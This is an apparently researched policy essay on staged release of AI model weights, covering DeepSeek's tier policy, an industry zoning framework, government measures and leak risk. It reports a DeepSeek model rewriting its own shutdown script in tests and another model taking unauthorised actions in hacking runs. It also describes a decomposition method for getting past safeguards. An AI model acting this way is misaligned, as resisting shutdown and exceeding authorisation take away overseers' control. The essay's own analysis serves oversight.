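OpenAI has published more cases. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) put the total at 19 by 16 October, most of them from May or June. The cases show what can go wrong, but readers can't work out how often OpenAI's agents misbehave without also knowing how many tasks the agents carried out and how the company searched for problems.

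AISI's figures are easier to interpret. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. Even this rate applies only to one difficult hacking task, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off, so it isn't a good estimate for everyday work such as helping someone with a spreadsheet.

Chris Painter, METR's president, told a US Senate subcommittee in September that policymakers needed reliable information about what AI systems have done (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). He was discussing the Hugging Face attack and similar cases across the industry. Comparing companies would require common rules on what counts as an incident and how thoroughly to search for one, just as astronomers need to know how Sloan chose the galaxies in a sample. Otherwise, a company that searches hard and publishes everything it finds could look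 more dangerous than one that barely searches.

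## Who could set and enforce the stages for powerful models?

Sloan's consortium could enforce its rules because it held the only copy of the data and its members wanted access to future data. No organisation has comparable control over all powerful AI models. A developer controls its own weights but not its rivals', and a government can regulate only the companies within its jurisdiction. Staging releases across the industry would probably mean dividing the consortium's jobs among several organisations.

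### Dividing up the consortium's jobs

Developers already admit members, in effect, when they choose who gets a model early. They know the model best, but they can leave out a critic or a competitor. A group of developers could agree on common criteria, which would limit favouritism by any one company but not by the group as a whole. A government can better judge whether an applicant is a security risk. *Beyond the Binary* suggests pairing AI safety institutes with national security agencies, so that evaluators can use classified information without publishing it. It also recommends learning from dbGaP and UK Biobank, two collections of biomedical data that only approved researchers can use.

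Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face could check people's identities before letting them download weights. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) consider platforms one of the main places where anyone can still exert control once weights are released. But they note that people upload modified copies, which don't reliably keep the original restrictions.

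Sloan also limited outside collaborators to one approved project. A developer can set a similar limit on hosted access, because it can see each account's requests and close accounts that exceed the limit. Once someone has the weights, the developer can only rely on their promise to comply. Meta's licence prohibited military uses, yet people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes.

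Anyone who controls the files can set a release date, but someone else may need to hold them to it. For Sloan, that was the National Science Foundation, through its agreement with the survey. For an AI developer, it would be a regulator or a major customer. Developers could also agree on dates among themselves, though competition law might not allow rivals to coordinate their launches. A hosting platform has little power to enforce a date because it can't publish files that haven't been uploaded.

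A developer can respond to a breach by closing an account, a group by expelling a member and a platform by deleting files. These penalties deter people who want later models, but not someone who needs only the current one. Governments can also fine or prosecute, if they can find the culprit and the law is clear. Tse and colleagues say it is still unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model to do harm.

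Appeals over model weights would need different rules from Sloan's, where the Advisory Council did little harm if it wrongly let an astronomer publish. An appeals body can reverse a wrongful refusal the following month, but nobody can undo a wrongful release of weights, so the weights should stay private while an appeal is under way. The body also shouldn't consist only of developers, who may want to delay a rival's model or set a lenient precedent for their own.

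### What governments have done

The European Union has gone furthest towards imposing legal duties. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. According to Tse and colleagues, it covers open models that pose systemic risks, and asks their developers to test them, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. Someone who significantly changes a model's abilities or risks can become subject to a developer's duties. This is sensible in principle, but a regulator would still have to find out who made the change.

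Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. None of these deadlines is for releasing or withholding weights. Auditors could still help in a staged release by checking whether a company had run the tests it said it had. But none of the six companies is Chinese, and Chinese developers produce many of the leading open-weight models.

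China's government could slow the release of Chinese open-weight models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) found that state support had contributed substantially to these models' success but was not guaranteed to continue. Observers have been predicting a crackdown since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that the open releases have kept coming.

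International agreement looks further off. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, 64 signatories backed a declaration endorsing open-source AI for the public, but the United States and Britain did not sign it. *Beyond the Binary* criticizes the declaration for not distinguishing the most advanced models from the rest. For now, developers make most decisions about weights.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

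On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on serious risks, including when it would withhold weights. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek assigns a separate tier in each area, so a model could be in the lowest tier for biological risks and the highest for cyberattacks.

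The fullest account of the conditions is in Chinese, by 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, for the technology site Zhidx:

| Tier | How the model compares with others | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | A routine risk assessment |
| L2 | At least level with that model, but below the frontier | Analysis of how close the model is to a "red line", strict safeguards, and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
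| L3 | At least level with the frontier | Analysis showing a sufficient margin of safety below the red lines, which DeepSeek must record |

A red line is an outcome that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. For L2 models, DeepSeek also says it will consider releasing in stages and give priority to safeguards that still work after release. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it can suspend the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

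Approval for hosted use doesn't count as approval to publish weights, and when DeepSeek tests a model it might publish, it leaves out the safeguards that run on its servers. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes tests by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without those safeguards and 12% of the time with them.

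The policy's main weakness is that DeepSeek judges itself. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams including product, operations, legal and safety. The committee can invite outside experts but doesn't have to. DeepSeek also keeps its own record of the safety margin, though it promises to publish with each model a summary of the test results and its reasons.

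The tiers also depend on how other models perform. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test, the frontier model scores 80 and DeepSeek's new model scores 65. The new model is in L2. If a rival then publishes weights that score 70, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 without becoming any safer, and no longer needs the committee's approval. This is partly reasonable because the rival's model has already made much of the dangerous capability available. But small increases in risk could add up across developers, so DeepSeek also assesses how much each release adds to the cumulative risk.

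It isn't clear whether the policy is still in force. The news site Guancha noticed on 4 December that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, and worked from copies that other people had saved. Its report, *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (观察者网, 2026), gives no reason for the removal, and DeepSeek may only be revising the document. Still, outsiders can't rely much on a rule that a company can withdraw so quickly.

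### A framework for other developers

Tse and colleagues published a framework for the wider industry in November 2026. Concordia AI wrote it with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. It puts models in three zones. A developer can publish the weights of a green-zone model, provided the risk would be acceptable even if someone removed its safeguards. A yellow-zone model needs restricted or staged access, such as hosting by the developer while it decides whether to publish the weights. For a red-zone model, the developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again.

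To choose a zone, a developer considers where people might use the model, who might misuse it and what a skilled attacker could make it do. The developer then weighs these against society's resilience, such as how well companies protect their computers and whether DNA suppliers screen orders. Tse and colleagues recommend lower danger thresholds for open weights than for hosted models, because a single expert can remove the safeguards and pass the altered model on to people who couldn't have removed them themselves.

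Resilience is a sensible criterion, but it is hard to apply to a public download. A country with good computer security might be ready for a model when its neighbour isn't, yet both would get the weights on the same day. A developer would have to set its threshold for the least prepared countries or accept that some will be exposed. The framework also relies on overall judgement rather than numerical limits, so two honest developers could put the same model in different zones.

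Its best example is Z.ai's own release of GLM-5.3, which went first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group of users of the hosted model, and finally to everyone as weights. This shows that a company can stage a release while competing with others, but the account is Z.ai's own and doesn't show that the stages reduced harm.

Tse and colleagues don't analyse how open release affects loss of control, because they found no substantial evidence that it makes the risk worse. Concordia AI's shutdown test gives some reason to reconsider, since anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the safeguards on DeepSeek's servers. The test covered one behaviour in an artificial setting, but including loss of control, as DeepSeek's policy does, seems wiser than leaving it out.

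### Taking a model through the stages

Suppose a group of developers agrees to follow common stages, and a government institute checks the evidence before each stage. In March, one developer finishes a model that is better at hacking than any open-weight model. The developer plans to offer hosted access to 20 vetted organisations immediately and to everyone in June, then publish the weights in September.

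In May the institute finds that users can get past the safeguards by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces. It postpones the June launch, and the developer spends six weeks fixing the fault. So far the scheme has worked well. The developer has lost some sales, but nobody outside the 20 organisations could exploit the fault.

In July, a company outside the group publishes the weights of a comparable model. Attackers with enough computing power no longer have to wait, so the September date offers much less protection against them. If the group keeps to its schedule, its members lose customers to a company that ignored the rules. If the group brings the date forward, any outsider can control the schedule by releasing first, and members have less reason to stay.

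*Beyond the Binary* gives an example of this mismatch. In 2025 Anthropic treated its hosted model Claude Opus 4 as potentially high-risk because it might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Around the same time, DeepSeek published updated R1 weights that scored higher on general benchmarks. General ability is only a rough guide to how much a model would help someone make a weapon, so R1 wasn't necessarily as dangerous as Opus 4. But neither company had to consider the other's assessment.

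The group could make some exceptions without abandoning its rules. For example, it could end the wait for defenders when a rival releases comparable weights, but still require its members to finish testing before they publish their own. That would help defenders catch up without assuming that a second model adds no risk.

### When a member leaks

Someone with approved access could undermine a staged release by leaking the weights. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and invited researchers to apply for the weights. It considered each application separately and allowed only non-commercial research. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous forum. Meta tried to have copies taken down, but people kept sharing them. In July it released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

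Meta's vetting was much like Sloan's, but Meta couldn't rely on expulsion as a penalty. Even if it had known who leaked the weights, expelling that person wouldn't have affected the copies.

The danger increases quickly with the number of institutions that hold the weights. If each has an independent chance p of leaking them in a year, the chance that at least one of n institutions does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

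If each institution independently had a 1% chance of a leak in a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% for a consortium of 11 institutions, 39% for 50 and 87% for 200. In practice the chances would differ between institutions, and a thief would probably choose the one with the weakest security. A consortium for weights would therefore have to be small, which would make it less fair and leave fewer outsiders to find problems.

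The developer could put a different hidden pattern in each member's copy, so that a leaked file would identify its source. This might deter a careless or disgruntled member, but Tse and colleagues warn that people can remove such patterns with some effort. A company framework on METR's site (2025) relies on ordinary security, such as encrypting unreleased weights and limiting the number of employees who can use them unmonitored. It requires this only for models at least as capable as some open-weight model already on the market, which is reasonable because people have little reason to steal a model when they can download a better one.

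Hosted access avoids most of this problem. Members can still share a password, but the developer can cancel it. Hosting is therefore the better choice for early stages, unless members need the weights themselves for their work.

### Delaying training instead

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently imposed delays before release, at the training stage. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that OpenAI said in November it had paused training of an internal model to meet its safety standards. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to allow more time to improve its protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposed a speed limit on using AI to develop more capable AI.

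Unlike a delay before release, a delay before training leaves no finished weights to steal in the meantime. It can also give safety researchers time to develop tests before the model exists. But it postpones the benefits for everyone, including the vetted defenders who might otherwise have had early access.

These pauses are also easier to reverse than a decision to publish weights. Each company can resume training when it likes, and a competitor may use the time to catch up. Both companies accepted a delay, which suggests that safety concerns can sometimes outweigh the pressure to compete. It is weaker evidence about whether they would accept a delay of a year, or one imposed by an outside body.

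### Which way should the default go?

Sloan published by default, whereas *Beyond the Binary* would have developers open advanced models only with credible evidence that they can manage the risks. DeepSeek's policy mixes the two approaches, since it normally publishes the weights of models below the level of the best open-weight model but requires evidence to publish one at the frontier.

The best argument for requiring evidence is that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't take them back once they're out. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. After its release, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually withdrawn, but copies stayed in circulation. Testing might have revealed the problem in time to fix it.

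The argument for releasing by default is that a developer can always find another reason to wait. No test can prove that a model will never help anyone do serious harm, and a company that makes money from hosted access may be happy to keep testing. The X-ray astronomers who spent years improving the ROSAT data had no such financial interest but still found it hard to stop. A default of release would make the developer explain each delay.

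The better default for a model depends on its benefits, its risks and how well testing can reveal the danger. As a rough example, suppose that delaying release for three months of testing would lose a quarter of the benefit the weights would bring in a year, that the model has a 1% chance of leading to a disaster, and that testing has a 50% chance of revealing the danger. Testing then has a 0.5% chance of preventing the disaster, so it is worthwhile if the harm would outweigh 50 years of the model's benefits (0.25 ÷ 0.005 = 50). If testing had only a 5% chance of revealing the danger, the harm would have to outweigh 500 years of benefits.

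Waiting could be justified even at the higher figure for a model that might help start a pandemic, but almost certainly not for one that might produce better spam. The calculation also shows that requiring tests isn't enough, because a long delay for poor tests has large downsides and provides little protection.

The availability of similar models strengthens the case for releasing another only when the existing models are a better substitute for attackers than for everyone else. People who favour release often argue that withholding a model does little good if similar ones are already available, but releasing it then also does less good. If an existing model provides 80% of the benefits and 80% of the danger, the benefits and danger added by the new release shrink by the same proportion, so the decision doesn't change.

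### Power and outside scrutiny

Advocates of open weights worry that staged access would give too much power to whoever runs the stages. Tse and colleagues cite Nvidia's July 2026 announcement of an Open Secure AI Alliance to support this argument. Open weights let more companies compete and let people in poorer countries adapt a model to languages its developer neglected. A hospital can also run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records elsewhere.

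Those who want limits on release can reply that the largest models are too expensive for most people to run, so publishing their weights might mainly help other large companies and well-funded attackers. Advocates can answer that ordinary users still benefit when several companies host the same model, as happened with Kimi K3, because no single company can raise the price or cut them off. This is a good reason to have several hosts, but a developer could provide some of the same benefit by licensing the weights to a few secure ones.

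The dispute over scrutiny is harder to settle. Researchers with the weights can examine a model's internal workings and check the developer's claims without asking permission. *Beyond the Binary* would let approved researchers download some of the riskier models, and let others experiment in a sandbox, a closed environment for using a model without getting its weights. This would allow a lot of useful research, provided that a neutral board, not the developer, chose the researchers.

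Advocates also point out that open-weight models haven't caused much documented serious harm so far. Transformer accepts this and says DeepSeek's V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but argues that developers should still test each model because a later one might be. Guancha reports that Alibaba and Tencent plan to reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models to make open release safer. If that works, more people could have the weights without being vetted, though defenders who need those abilities would have to get them some other way.
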